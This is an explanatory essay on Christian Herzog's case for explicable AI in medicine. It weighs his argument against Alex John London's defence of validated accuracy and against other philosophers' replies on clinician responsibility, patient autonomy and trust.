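# Christian Herzog on the ethical and epistemological value of explicable AI in medicine

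## Herzog's article and the terms it uses

A clinical decision-support system is software that gives a clinician a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a treatment recommendation for a particular patient. Many recent systems learn their task from large collections of past cases, and often nobody, including the engineers, can follow how they get from a patient's data to an output. Some ethicists hold that such a system need only be accurate and properly tested. Others hold that clinicians and their patients also need to know the grounds for its output. Christian Herzog (2022), in *On the Ethical and Epistemological Utility of Explicable AI in Medicine*, argued for the second view. The argument has an ethical part, about patients and their dealings with doctors, and an epistemological part, about how medicine gains knowledge.

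### Black boxes, white boxes and explanations

A pathologist who runs a scan of a lymph node through such a system might get back only the label "metastatic", which means that a cancer has spread to the node from elsewhere in the body. The pathologist cannot tell whether the system responded to misshapen cells, which a colleague would also point to, or to some quirk of the scanner. The system is a black box, meaning that people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, even if they know how engineers built it. This is different from secrecy, because the pathologist would be no closer to knowing why this node got this label even if a company published all its code. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) counts deep neural networks, support vector machines and random forests, three widely used families of machine-learning methods, among the black boxes.

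One remedy is to build an interpretable model, or white box, which is simple or structured enough for people to follow its workings. For the lymph node, it might add up points for features such as enlarged nuclei and irregular cell borders, and return "metastatic" above a certain total. The pathologist could redo the sum by hand and dispute any item in it. A post hoc explanation leaves the black box as it is and uses a second method to account for the output afterwards, such as a heat map that colours the parts of the scan with the most influence on the label. The heat map can be incomplete or wrong because it only describes the model's computation, whereas the points total is the computation itself. White boxes also have a practical problem. Herzog's 2021 comment *On the risk of confusing interpretability with explicability* points out that developers lack good tools for making them understandable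 to users.

*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (Adams, 2023) describes an imaginary hospital where a doctor must decide which pneumonia patients to admit. A colleague offers a model that predicts each patient's risk of death. The model, which comes from the research literature and is often cited there, has learned that asthma lowers the risk. This was true in its training data because patients with asthma had gone to intensive care, received aggressive treatment and died less often. A hospital that used the model to decide admissions would send such patients home without the treatment that had kept them alive. Anyone who knows about lungs could catch this error and retrain the model. Adams worries more about errors nobody would think to look for, and holds that a doctor who used the model knowing it might contain them would be acting irresponsibly.

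### Floridi's principle of explicability

Herzog took the word "explicability" from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who chaired the scientific committee of AI4People, a European initiative on the ethics of AI in society. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) collected six statements of principle for AI, including the Asilomar AI Principles, the Montreal Declaration and a code from a UK House of Lords committee, which together contained 47 principles. The AI4People committee compared these with the four principles common in bioethics: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy (let people decide about their own treatment) and justice (share benefits and burdens fairly).

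The four principles covered most of the demands in the documents, but not the demand that people be able to understand how AI systems reach decisions and hold someone to account for them. This demand appeared under various names, such as "transparency", "accountability" and "intelligibility". Floridi and colleagues made it a fifth principle, explicability, and defined it by two questions. "How does it work?" concerns intelligibility, and "Who is responsible for the way it works?" concerns accountability. In the lymph node example, a points total would help with intelligibility, while accountability would require a hospital, a manufacturer or a doctor to answer for a wrong label.

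They justify the addition by pointing to a difficulty in the medical analogy. In a clinic it is usually clear who gives treatment and who receives it. With AI, "we" may be the doctor, the patient or both, because a small fraction of humanity designs systems that change the lives of nearly everyone else, and at best a few experts understand how those systems work. The four older principles are therefore not enough on their own. People cannot judge whether a system does good or harm without understanding what it does to people, or sensibly hand over a decision without knowing how the system would act in their place. Justice also requires that people and organisations answer for bad outcomes, which takes some understanding of why the outcomes arose.

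That step from responsibility to understanding is disputable. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* separates the technical problem of opening a black box from the ethical problem of using a closed one in medical decisions, and holds that people can address the ethical problem without solving the technical one. If so, a hospital might decide who is responsible for a wrong "metastatic" result even if nobody can explain why the software produced it.

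The principle still spread quickly. In 2019, Scott Robbins of Delft University of Technology, a critic of the principle, remarked that Microsoft, Google, the World Economic Forum and the European Commission's draft guidelines all had some version of it, and that such wide agreement is rare.

### Does medicine need a fifth principle?

Some ethicists want medical AI to be explicable but see no need for a new principle, a position Adams calls reductionist. Frank Ursin and colleagues, who considered the views of professional bodies in radiology, derived each demand of explicability from the four existing principles. Beneficence and non-maleficence already require doctors to explain their reasoning, and encourage developers to build systems that humans can oversee. Autonomy requires an honest exchange in which patients come to understand their situation. Justice requires that patients can understand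 a decision and appeal against it. João Cortese and colleagues argued that if explicability matters only together with other principles, it is a condition for meeting them rather than a principle itself. The critics can cite Tom Beauchamp, who devised the four principles with James Childress and reserved the word "principles" for the most general standards of conduct.

Adams answers that this sets the bar too high. On an older reading of Beauchamp and Childress, principles sit at a middle level, where followers of rival moral theories can all accept them and they are still definite enough to guide practice. Adams thinks explicability qualifies because every plausible theory will grant that professionals must understand what they work with to be held responsible, and that it is reckless to use tools one knows one cannot understand. There is also a precedent in the "mutuality principle" that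 Joseph DeMarco proposed in 2005, under which people should look for ways to make basic moral values strengthen one another, so that they need not sacrifice one for another. It is a principle about the other four principles, and Adams thinks explicability can be one too.

DeMarco's argument for mutuality is an imperfect precedent for explicability. DeMarco held that nobody could derive mutuality from the four principles, whereas Ursin and colleagues did derive explicability from them. Adams does more to widen the meaning of "principle" than to fault the derivations. The point about recklessness is even weaker as common ground, because people who think tested accuracy is enough deny it.

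Adams also responds to the objection that this is a double standard. Doctors often cannot say how they reached a judgement, so a principle against opaque decisions would seem to count against much of ordinary medicine too. Adams replies that a doctor's reasoning comes from training and professional norms, which outsiders can examine even when the doctor cannot report the reasons. An AI system's output, Adams argues, has no such reliable link to norms that people have thought through and accepted.

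The status of the principle matters less to Herzog's argument than one might expect. Both camps want explicable systems in medicine, and in the 2022 article Herzog defends explicability mainly for what it does for other values, which a reductionist can accept. Herzog (2022) goes further in a companion paper, *Inexplicable AI in Medicine as a Form of Epistemic Oppression*, arguing that inexplicable systems can, under certain conditions, exclude doctors and patients from producing medical knowledge, and that this exclusion is wrong in itself as well as harmful. Someone who accepts this has an objection to black boxes that greater accuracy might outweigh but cannot remove.

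### From control engineering to medical ethics

Herzog trained as an engineer. He received a doctorate in control theory, the study of how to regulate machines and processes automatically, from Hamburg University of Technology in 2015, and moved that year to the Institute for Electrical Engineering in Medicine at the University of Lübeck. He began shifting his research towards ethics in 2016 and later completed a master's degree in applied and professional ethics at the University of Leeds. He has headed Lübeck's Ethical Innovation Hub since January 2020 and has been professor for the ethical, legal and social aspects of AI there since 2023.

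The engineering background shows in an earlier conference paper. Herzog (2019), in *Technological Opacity of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, began with a known hazard of automatic control: a controller can compensate for a fault so well that nobody notices the trend until it is too late to correct. Machine learning in medicine, he argued, can hide things in more ways than that, and he distinguished six forms of opacity:

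- secrecy, where a company deliberately conceals how its product works
- technical illiteracy, where people lack the training to understand it
- complexity, where even experts struggle to follow what a learning algorithm does
- techno-social interdependence, where people cannot foresee what a technology will do to society
- transdisciplinarity, where a project needs both engineering and medical knowledge and the team misses something that matters in practice, such as how a hospital organises its work
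- technology-driven processes, where a patient at the end of a procedure cannot see what part software played in it or how competently the staff used it

Secrecy, illiteracy and complexity come from earlier work by Jenna Burrell, and techno-social opacity from Shannon Vallor. Herzog added the other two.

Only complexity matches the black box in the strict sense, so a method that opened every black box would leave much of the list unaddressed. The paper gives an example of opacity in a process. A hospital might save money by buying software that detects one kind of abnormality in heart traces. A cardiologist reading the same traces would sometimes notice a different disease by accident. The patient expects a full examination and does not know that nobody is looking for anything else. They would not learn this even from a perfect explanation of the software's output.

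Herzog was also cautious in 2019 about post hoc explanation. He wrote that it gives a look into a finished model, but that the developers may still have arrived at the model by trial and error. He compared this unfavourably with his own field, where engineers use black-box models conservatively, with highly structured data, attention to their modelling assumptions, and verification of the result. He also worried that if companies come to hold the data and the algorithms, what medicine learns from its patients could become commercial property and opaque to science. The 2022 article makes a related, constructive claim that explicable systems can help researchers learn from practice.

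### The thesis and its opponent

Most writers on the subject use the term "explainability". Herzog prefers "explicability" because it combines two requirements, that a system communicate information effectively to people and that it do so "in a manner that allows accountable use". An explanation that satisfied a computer scientist but gave the pathologist nothing to act on would meet neither requirement. Floridi's question about accountability concerns whoever is responsible for the way a system works, which points first to the organisations that develop and deploy it. Herzog's phrase "accountable use" shifts some of the emphasis to the clinician who relies on the system.

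Herzog argues that explicable algorithms strengthen autonomy, beneficence and fairness in medicine. Some of the benefit comes immediately, in the contact between doctor and patient, and some comes over years, as explanations help medical research and clinical practice inform each other, which Herzog calls research-practice feedback. Both depend on what he calls an explanatory interface, the part of a system that shows users the grounds for its recommendation. A doctor who can see those grounds can disagree with them and choose another treatment. For instance, a doctor could reject a recommended dose after seeing that it was based on a kidney test they knew was out of date.

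Herzog sums up the opposing view in the phrase "whatever heals is right". On this view, results justify a medical tool, and a black box that diagnoses better than the alternatives needs no further defence. Alex John London carefully defends a related view in his 2019 case for accuracy over explanation. Herzog also takes results into account, and he expects explicable systems to lead to better health in the end. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which results to count, and over how long a period.

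Herzog first defends explicable AI against well-known arguments, then gives ethical and epistemological reasons for wanting it in medicine. He argues that it supports shared decisions between doctor and patient, treatment that patients are more willing to follow because it fits their lives, and feedback between practice and research. He also sets out the risks of doing without it.

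## Is validated accuracy enough? London's argument and the replies

The best-known case for choosing accuracy over explanation is a 2019 essay by Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable. They found neither a consensus nor a trend over time, and London and Floridi came up repeatedly as the figureheads of the two sides.

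### London's argument

London begins with structural engineering, a field where explanation deserves its prestige. An engineer designing a bridge knows which features of the site and the materials matter, can quantify them, and can simulate how the bridge will behave under load to within a small margin of error. The engineer's explanations are valuable because they rest on a good causal model. Clients can see why some choices are fixed and others negotiable, and can hold the engineer to account for avoidable mistakes. London traces this ideal to the ancient Greek notion of a *techne*, a productive craft with a theory of why its methods work.

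London thinks medicine, long treated as a model techne, often falls short of one. Clinicians prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and it is still uncertain why it works. Aristotle called people who get results from experience but cannot explain them "empirics", and thought they often did better than people who knew only the theory.

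Plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the treated group had more cancer and more deaths than the control group. London adds that roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved for any use.

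Doctors' reasoning is often opaque too. Their patients differ from the people in clinical trials, so doctors adjust for age, sex or other illnesses, using associations they have learned from experience. Others may be unable to tell what information went into such a judgement, or whether an equally qualified colleague would agree. London sees one advantage for software here, because people can readily measure its accuracy and improve it step by step.

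He concludes that where medicine knows little about causes, confidence in a tool has to come from testing. Regulators should limit each system to specific tasks for which tests have shown it to be accurate and reliable, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He asks for a good deal of testing:

- Developers should match the data and methods to the decision the system will support, and state clearly which uses they have tested.
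- They should try the system on several data sets that reflect the variety of real clinics, and look for the conditions under which its accuracy breaks down.
- Before clinical use, prospective trials should compare it with standard care on clinically meaningful outcomes. If humans do the same task, studies should compare their accuracy with the machine's.
- After deployment, there should be regular audits, because clinical conditions change.

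London thinks such a regime also provides accountability, because people can use a system for the tasks it does best even if nobody knows why it does them well. In Floridi's terms, London offers a way to answer "Who is responsible for the way it works?" without a full answer to "How does it work?"

London's most quoted phrase, "a lethal prejudice", applies only to a blanket preference for simpler models when there is no concrete assurance that other benefits to patients make up for the lost accuracy. It would not apply to a hospital with good evidence that a simpler model did more good overall.

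### What lost accuracy costs

Suppose a hospital network screens 10,000 people for a disease that 1% of them have, so 100 are ill. A black box has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it detects 90 of the 100. An interpretable model has a sensitivity of 85% and detects 85, so choosing it means missing five more ill people. London calls the preference for interpretable models lethal because of missed cases like these.

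In the same example, the clinician still has to sort correct alarms from false ones, even though the black box is accurate. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 healthy people. That gives 495 false alarms alongside the 90 correct ones, so fewer than one alarm in six is correct. A doctor who can see the grounds for each alarm might sort them better than one who sees only the word "positive", but might also wrongly dismiss some of the correct ones, and we can't tell from the accuracy figures which is more likely.

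### The asthma case

The pneumonia model in Adams's imaginary hospital comes from a report by Rich Caruana and colleagues. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk because intensive care had saved so many of them. According to London, it was a neural network that predicted deaths more accurately than the alternatives. Caruana's team came to prefer less accurate, more transparent models in which they could adjust the weight for asthma.

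Critics of black boxes take this as a clear case for interpretability, because the problem didn't show in the network's accuracy but would have shown in a visible weight.

London replies that the network's low figure for asthma was correct as a prediction of who would die under standard care, which is what the data recorded. A hospital could use such predictions to find groups of patients for whom standard care is not enough. But deciding whom to admit requires an estimate of the risk of death *without* treatment. The data were a poor guide to this for many patients, not only those with asthma, because everyone's outcome reflected the care they had received. Adjusting one weight would leave the other distortions in place. London argues that if the records had included each patient's treatment in detail, even a simple model would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care.

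This is a convincing account of what went wrong, but it doesn't explain how anyone would have noticed. More testing on patients from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the network's accuracy, because those patients received the same care. A prospective trial could have exposed the error, but some people with asthma might have been sent home in the process. It would be much better to ask beforehand what the score measures, and a weight that has the wrong sign is a strong reason to ask. London worries about the opposite case, where the visible associations all look sensible and people may therefore mistake them for causes and use the model for untested tasks.

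### Is an AI system like a drug?

Véliz and colleagues object to the comparison with aspirin and lithium because aspirin works the same way from one year to the next, while many algorithms change as they take in new information. Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022) cite this reply in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*.

Blackman and Veerapen quote two further objections from the literature. One is that results from drug trials often carry over to patients elsewhere, whereas a model's accuracy can fall badly at another hospital in the same city. One system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, did better than expert ophthalmologists during training, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand produced many images that it could not grade. London's regime partly addresses this objection, since he wants tests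 in varied settings and audits afterwards, and explaining the system's outputs would not have solved the lighting problem.

The other objection is about lithium, and testing does less to answer it. A doctor may not know how lithium works but does know why they chose it for this patient, and can decide against it if the trials included few people of the patient's age or ethnicity. With a black box, the doctor doesn't know which factors went into the recommendation. If developers published who was in their test data, doctors could likewise decide against a recommendation when the data included few people like the patient. But they still couldn't tell whether the system had overlooked something unusual about the patient.

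Pierce and colleagues point to a problem that arises before anyone measures accuracy, which is that models can define the same condition differently. A review of models that predict acute kidney injury, a rapid decline in kidney function, found 44 definitions of it. Most of the models claimed to use the same widely accepted definition, but most interpretations of it left out urine output, the part of the definition that best predicts how patients will fare. Two models could therefore report the same accuracy while predicting different things. Pierce and colleagues want developers to state exactly what their terms mean, which they call semantic transparency. This doesn't explain how a model reaches its predictions, but without it a doctor cannot know what a validated model is predicting.

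### Herzog's replies

Herzog's replies mostly concern benefits of explicability that accuracy doesn't measure. One is the doctor's ability to disagree with the system, which matters when it is right for most patients but wrong for the one being treated.

Explicability can also help doctors fit a treatment to a patient's life. A system might recommend a diabetes drug to a lorry driver because the drug gives the best control of blood sugar on average. But the drug sometimes makes blood sugar drop suddenly, which is dangerous at the wheel. If the driver and the doctor can see that the recommendation is based only on average control, they can choose a slightly weaker drug that the driver will actually take. Herzog expects explicable systems to lead to more individual decisions like this, and to patients following their treatment more closely.

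London could accept all of this as a reason for explanations if someone showed that it happens. If explanations help patients stick to their treatment and stay healthier, a trial with clinically meaningful outcomes should detect it. On these points Herzog is predicting effects on health, so London's demand for "concrete assurance" is a fair response.

They disagree more about how to weigh short-term against long-term benefits. In his companion paper on epistemic oppression, Herzog grants that inexplicable AI may bring tempting short-term benefits, but holds that these should not outweigh the long-term advantages of a patient-centred and individualised medicine. In the screening example, the short-term benefit is five more people diagnosed in every 10,000. Herzog's argument gives a reason to look for the later gains, but to justify giving up those diagnoses, a doctor who has to choose a system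 this year would need some idea of how large and how likely the gains are.

### Research-practice feedback

The main long-term gain Herzog has in mind is feedback between research and practice. For example, a system might show a doctor the grounds for its recommendation, and the doctor might notice that it gives weight to something odd or ignores something important. Researchers could then investigate and use what they find to develop a better system or a better treatment. With a black box, the doctor can report that a label was wrong but can say little about why.

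London's distinction between associations and causes is a serious difficulty for this. He mentions a system that associated a negative cocaine test in a patient's record with a higher chance of readmission to hospital. An explanatory interface could display this link, but that wouldn't help anyone prevent readmissions, because the link doesn't show what a negative test indicates about a patient or how it relates to whatever causes the readmission. The explanation could describe the system accurately and still mislead a researcher who took the link for a cause.

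Herzog's argument can survive this if explanations only have to suggest what to study next. A doctor might guess that colleagues order cocaine tests for a particular kind of patient, and a researcher could check. In the exchanges that Blackman and Veerapen collected, some supporters of explainable AI similarly argue that correlations revealed by explanations may turn out to be real, previously unknown biomedical relationships. Opponents warn against relying on mechanisms, citing the drugs against irregular heartbeats that doctors gave some patients after repeated heart attacks. Doctors expected the drugs to prevent deaths, but they increased them. Any hypothesis drawn from an explanation would need its own trial, and London's figures on failed drugs suggest that most would not pass. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) sets out to map the gap between what philosophers expect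 of a medical explanation and what current AI explanations deliver.

The asthma case is a small example of the feedback working. People who knew how hospitals treat asthma looked at what a model had learned and recognised the effect of intensive care. They learned something about their data, though not about the biology of asthma. The case supports giving explanations to people who build and study medical AI. It supports requiring an explanation at every bedside less strongly, because researchers could examine a model without involving the doctors who use it.

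Herzog's later work suggests why he would not be content with that arrangement. In *Relational Ethics and Structural Epistemic Injustice of AI in Medicine*, Herzog and Branford (2025) argue that decision support risks shutting patients and medical staff out of learning processes that good medicine depends on. These include learning about a patient's values, idea of good health and ways of living with a disease. Researchers who study a model on their own may never hear about this. It also matters for validation, because someone has to decide which outcomes a trial should measure, and patients have views on that.

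### Ratti and the lymph-node assistant

The philosopher Emanuele Ratti developed the idea of the explanatory interface in a 2022 commentary on Herzog's article. He doubts that "trust" is the right word for our dealings with machines, and looks for a clearer purpose for explanations. He borrows the distinction between a tool's effect and its purpose from the philosophy of engineering. An electric screwdriver's effect is to turn screws, but its purpose might be to help someone hang paintings. The effect of a medical AI system is often just a label, while its purpose is to help with a larger task such as diagnosis.

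Ratti's example is LYNA, the Lymph Node Assistant, which a team at Google developed to tell normal lymph nodes from metastatic ones. It does this very well, though the task is hard even for trained pathologists. But a diagnosis also draws on an interview, a physical examination and other tests, and the label "metastatic" alone gives the pathologist little to connect with them. The developers can add a heat map, computed pixel by pixel, and the areas it highlights might contain pleomorphic cells, which vary in size and shape and are often a feature of breast carcinoma. The pathologist would then know something about the type of cell as well as the presence of cancer, and could rule out some hypotheses and pursue others. Ratti still regards the result as one piece of evidence among several.

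This makes Herzog's idea more concrete and easier to test. If LYNA's purpose is to help pathologists reach a diagnosis, a trial could compare pathologists who see the heat map with others who see only the label. Such a trial would be useful because heat maps can mislead. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes their "interpretability gap": they show where a system found something important, but not what it found there. People tend to fill the gap with whatever they would have looked for themselves. A pathologist might see pleomorphic cells in the highlighted area and wrongly assume that LYNA had responded to them.

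### Other answers to London

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue that a blanket preference for accuracy could itself be a lethal prejudice, to use London's phrase. Patients benefit from a system only if doctors act well on its output, and people often reject algorithms even after seeing them perform well. This "algorithm aversion" is most common among experts in the relevant field, among people who have seen the system make a mistake, and where the system seems opaque. In the screening example, doctors who acted on every correct alarm from the interpretable model would catch 85 ill people. If they dismissed one in ten of the black box's correct alarms, they would catch 81. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard also note in passing that some experts dispute whether interpretability reduces accuracy at all.

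The argument is strong against anyone who would adopt a system because of its test scores alone. It is weaker against London, because he also wants trials in clinical practice, which would show if doctors were ignoring good advice. Hatherley and colleagues add that designers have a reason to build interpretable systems even if clinicians' preference for them is unjustified, because a system can't help anyone unless people use it. That is sensible, although a hospital might also try to change the clinicians' minds. Hatherley and colleagues don't want to ban black boxes, and accept that they could bring substantial benefits.

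Holm describes a dispute between two views. On the Validation View, a doctor may use a black box's output if the system has passed the kind of tests that drugs and devices must pass. On the Explanation View, the doctor must also have a post hoc explanation of why the system produced that output. Holm defends the Explanation View for decisions that doctor and patient should make together, and allows that validation may be enough elsewhere. The main example, from Bjerring and Busch, is a system that ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. It lists the side effects but doesn't explain why it ranks this treatment above the alternatives. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate, but that does little to help her decide whether to have the operation.

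Holm is right that the patient lacks something important, but reliable estimates of her chances under each treatment, and knowing what the system counts as a good result, might help her more than an account of the model's workings. If the system ranks treatments by survival alone, and she would accept a slightly higher risk to avoid the operation, the ranking does not show which treatment is best for her. A black box could supply well-tested estimates of her chances. This reading fits Holm's own remark that treatment decisions always involve the patient's values.

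Pierce and colleagues divide the question by time. For today's patient, they think that accuracy is usually enough and that a doctor may use a system that is more accurate than any other available tool. They add an example in which theory misled doctors. Dopamine makes the kidneys produce more urine, so doctors gave it to prevent acute kidney injury, until randomised trials linked it to more kidney injury and more deaths. They fully endorse London's proposal to restrict systems to the tasks they have been tested for.

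But they see medicine's ignorance of causes as a reason to try harder to understand them. They say the medical community has a duty, for the sake of future patients, to keep looking for causal explanations, partly because accuracy will suffer otherwise. For example, an algorithm may have learned to recognise a lung disease partly from the type of X-ray machine that took the picture. It will do well until someone uses it in a hospital with different machines, and researchers need some understanding of the disease to know that the algorithm should ignore the type of machine.

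## Clinicians' responsibility, patients' trust and human oversight

Herzog's ethical case for explicability begins with a doctor's ability to disagree with the system. Accuracy figures describe a system's performance across thousands of patients, but a doctor is responsible for each one. A doctor can reject a black box's recommendation, but without knowing what it is based on. This matters for responsibility because people usually blame someone for a bad decision only if that person could have known better and acted differently.

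### When a doctor contradicts a black box

Suppose a dermatologist examines a mole and judges it harmless, while a black-box AI labels it a melanoma. Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler (2024), of the National Center for Tumor Diseases in Heidelberg, analyse such conflicts in *Percentages and reasons*. They use the philosopher Thomas Kelly's distinction between first-order evidence, which bears directly on a question, and higher-order evidence, which indicates that someone else has evidence. Seeing rain fall is first-order evidence that it rained, while a friend's report of the rain is higher-order evidence.

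A dermatologist has first-order evidence from the look of the mole and the patient's history. If a colleague disagreed, they could show each other the features they had relied on. A black-box system provides only its diagnosis and a record of how often it has been right. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens had already argued in 2020 that such a system could leave doctors accountable for a diagnosis they cannot evaluate.

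Herrmann and colleagues think the hardest case, in which the system is more accurate overall than the doctor, is also the most relevant. In their example, the system is right in 95% of cases and the doctor in 85%. On a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right whenever they disagree. Out of 100 patients, the system makes 5 mistakes and the doctor makes 15. If they never make a mistake about the same patient, they disagree 20 times and the system is right in 15 of those. If the doctor is also wrong about all 5 patients the system gets wrong, they disagree only 10 times and the system is right every time. So the system is right in at least three-quarters of the disagreements.

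Herrmann and colleagues argue that the system's higher percentage does not settle the matter in its favour, because the two percentages are not comparable. The doctor knows a good deal about when the 85% applies, including whether they are tired, whether the image comes from an unfamiliar device and whether this is a textbook case. They know much less about when the system falls below its 95%, because it can fail on cases that look easy to a person. One image classifier labelled a dragonfly a manhole cover with a probability of 99%. In a hospital, a new camera or a different contrast medium could cause similar errors without changing the image in any way a doctor would notice.

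Some experiments have found that people can predict which pictures an AI system will get wrong. Herrmann and colleagues doubt that this carries over to medicine, because the participants could see for themselves what each picture showed, whereas a dermatologist consults the system because the answer isn't obvious.

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the doctor cannot resolve the conflict rationally. This seems too strong. A doctor with no reason to suspect an error should lean towards the system, as they would towards any test with a better record than their own judgement. Always deferring would give 95 correct answers in 100, compared with 85 for never deferring. Without such a reason, the doctor cannot tell which five of the system's answers are wrong. Sometimes they will have one, and Herrmann and colleagues accept that a doctor may override the output because of something the system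 had no access to, such as a smell or the feel of a lump. They also set aside cases where the doctor could settle the question by gathering more evidence. With a suspicious mole, that would often mean taking a biopsy.

### What the grounds would add

Herzog's explanatory interface is meant to help with those five mistakes. Herrmann and colleagues mention a real melanoma classifier that responded to marks doctors had drawn on the skin. A dermatologist who saw a heat map centred on those marks could discount the classifier's label at once.

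A heat map that highlights tissue far from the suspected tumour would be harder to use, because the highlighting could be an error like the manhole cover or point to a real sign of disease that medicine has not yet discovered. The second possibility is plausible because severe chronic diseases affect the whole body and software can take in more of an image than a person would. Herrmann and colleagues consider whether showing the doctor similar cases from the training data would help. They think not, because someone would still have to find out whether the shared feature was a coincidence. They do not think the doctor treating the patient should be responsible for that research.

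Scott Robbins's 2019 objection to the principle of explicability starts from a similar premise, that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable for the decision. Robbins argues that if we know those considerations, we can write them into ordinary software and don't need machine learning.

Robbins's objection overlooks how much harder it can be to program good reasons than to recognise them. Pathologists know that enlarged, irregular nuclei count towards a diagnosis of cancer, but it is much harder to write rules that find such nuclei in any scan and give them the right weight. A machine learning system can find and weigh them, and the pathologist can check that it responded to the right kind of feature. The objection has more force when a system is valuable because it finds patterns nobody knew about. The doctor then has no list of acceptable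 considerations to check it against and must again rely on its track record.

Robbins also holds that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, rather than on what kind of entity made the decision. Herzog could accept much of this, since wrong medical decisions often do harm. Accepting it would mean asking for explanations of particular uses of AI in medicine rather than of every system in a hospital.

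### How much should the doctor answer for?

Supporters of explicable AI often appeal to due diligence, a professional's duty to take reasonable care. Blackman and Veerapen quote the argument that doctors can cite this duty to insist that manufacturers build explicable systems. Blackman and Veerapen reject the idea that using an unexplained system is careless in itself. They compare this to following clinical practice guidelines, which are published treatment recommendations. Doctors follow guidelines without redoing the analysis behind them, but remain responsible for deciding whether a guideline suits their patient.

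The comparison shows that responsible doctors can rely on reasoning they have not checked. But it has the same problem as the comparison with lithium, because a doctor can see why a guideline applies to a particular patient but not which factors determined a black box's output.

Blackman and Veerapen also complain that many arguments for explainability treat the use of an unexplained system as automated decision-making, or assume that the doctor will use nothing else. The dermatologist can consult a black box, treat its label as one finding among several, and still make the decision. This is a good answer to people who picture the machine replacing the doctor, but it helps the dermatologist less, because they still have to decide how much weight to give the label against their own examination.

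*Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024) argues that the purpose of doctors' freedom to disagree with an AI system is to promote the patient's health. If so, Herzog cannot count every disagreement as a benefit, since some doctors will overrule the system when it is right.

Herrmann and colleagues question whether the doctor should always carry what they call ultimate responsibility, meaning responsibility for countering the system's errors. They give two examples from surgery. Engineers are developing software that recommends a stitching pattern during heart valve repair, when the surgeon has only minutes to act. Another tool in development shows whether blood is reaching a newly made join between two parts of the body, which surgeons otherwise have no good way to see. It would be unreasonable to demand that the surgeon understand and correct these systems, so Herrmann and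 colleagues suggest limiting the doctor's responsibility in such cases. One option they discuss is placing more of it on manufacturers and health institutions.

This is closer to Floridi's question about who is responsible for the way a system works than to Herzog's emphasis on accountable use by the clinician. An explanation can even work against the doctor, because a hospital that has installed a heat map may be tempted to blame the doctor for any error the map could have revealed, however little time they had to study it. Herrmann and colleagues do not reject explainable AI, and note that there are other arguments for it.

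### Shared decisions and treatment that fits a life

Herzog argues that explicable systems support patients' autonomy "by allowing more individual decision-making and, hence, lifestyle-compatible interventions". A lorry driver, for example, might settle on a weaker diabetes drug with the doctor. Herzog also argues that these systems improve compliance, meaning that patients keep to their treatment.

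Suppose a woman on a remote farm needs a blood thinner. A system recommends warfarin, an older drug that requires regular blood tests, and the nearest clinic is two hours away. If the system recommended warfarin because her kidneys are weak and the newer drugs could be dangerous for her, she has a serious reason to put up with the trips. If it recommended warfarin because it is cheap, she might reasonably ask for something else. She needs to know the reason for the recommendation to respond to it sensibly.

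Her doctor might be able to work this out without the system's help, because much of what she needs to know concerns the drugs. In the debate over informed consent that Blackman and Veerapen review, one side wants patients to understand how a recommendation was reached, while the other thinks they only need to understand the likely benefits and harms. Blackman and Veerapen compare unexplained AI with idiopathic disease, which has no known cause, and with diagnoses that doctors reach by ruling out everything else. Patients make decisions about their treatment in these cases too, even though no one can tell them everything.

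*Rethinking explainability* (2022) argues that explainability concerns doctors more than patients, and that its absence adds nothing new to the consultation. Patients have long accepted blood tests and scans without being able to describe how they work. But unlike a blood test, which provides a measurement, a treatment recommendation includes a judgement about what is worth pursuing. A patient may disagree with that judgement even if she accepts the measurements.

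A full account of the software would be of little use to the farmer, and a single sentence about her kidneys might be enough. *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making* proposes combining thorough validation with practical explanations that leave a good deal out but help a doctor and patient decide in a specific situation.

Herzog's claim about compliance is more speculative than the claim about autonomy, and compliance and autonomy can conflict. A patient who understands why a system recommends a drug may decide not to take it. Her refusal could be a success for her autonomy even though it would count as a failure in a study of compliance. Explanations improve both only if they lead to a treatment she is willing to take, as Herzog hopes they will.

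### Can patients trust a machine?

Advocates of explainable AI often say that it would make medical AI more trustworthy. Ratti, who otherwise sympathises with Herzog, objects that trust is a relationship between people. When we trust someone, we make ourselves vulnerable to them, expect them to treat that vulnerability with care, and blame them if they don't. It would be odd to blame software in this way, because it never cared about us. Ratti draws on a remark by Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins that we rely on inanimate objects rather than trust them.

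People who say they trust a bridge or a pair of brakes usually mean that they expect it to work, which Ratti calls reliance. Distinguishing reliance from trust helps show what evidence is relevant. A patient deciding whether to rely on a melanoma classifier should ask about its error rate on patients like them. An explanation of one output doesn't provide that rate, and Ratti points out that there is little agreement on how to judge the methods that produce the explanations.

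The claim about trust is partly right if we apply it to the doctor. The farmer trusts her doctor to look after her interests, including by not passing on a recommendation that makes no sense for her. A doctor who knows the grounds for a recommendation is better placed to deserve this trust, because they can tell her why they agree with the system or admit that they don't. A doctor using a black box can also act in a trustworthy way, by telling her that the system has a good record but that nobody knows why it chose warfarin. She would then have less information to rely on.

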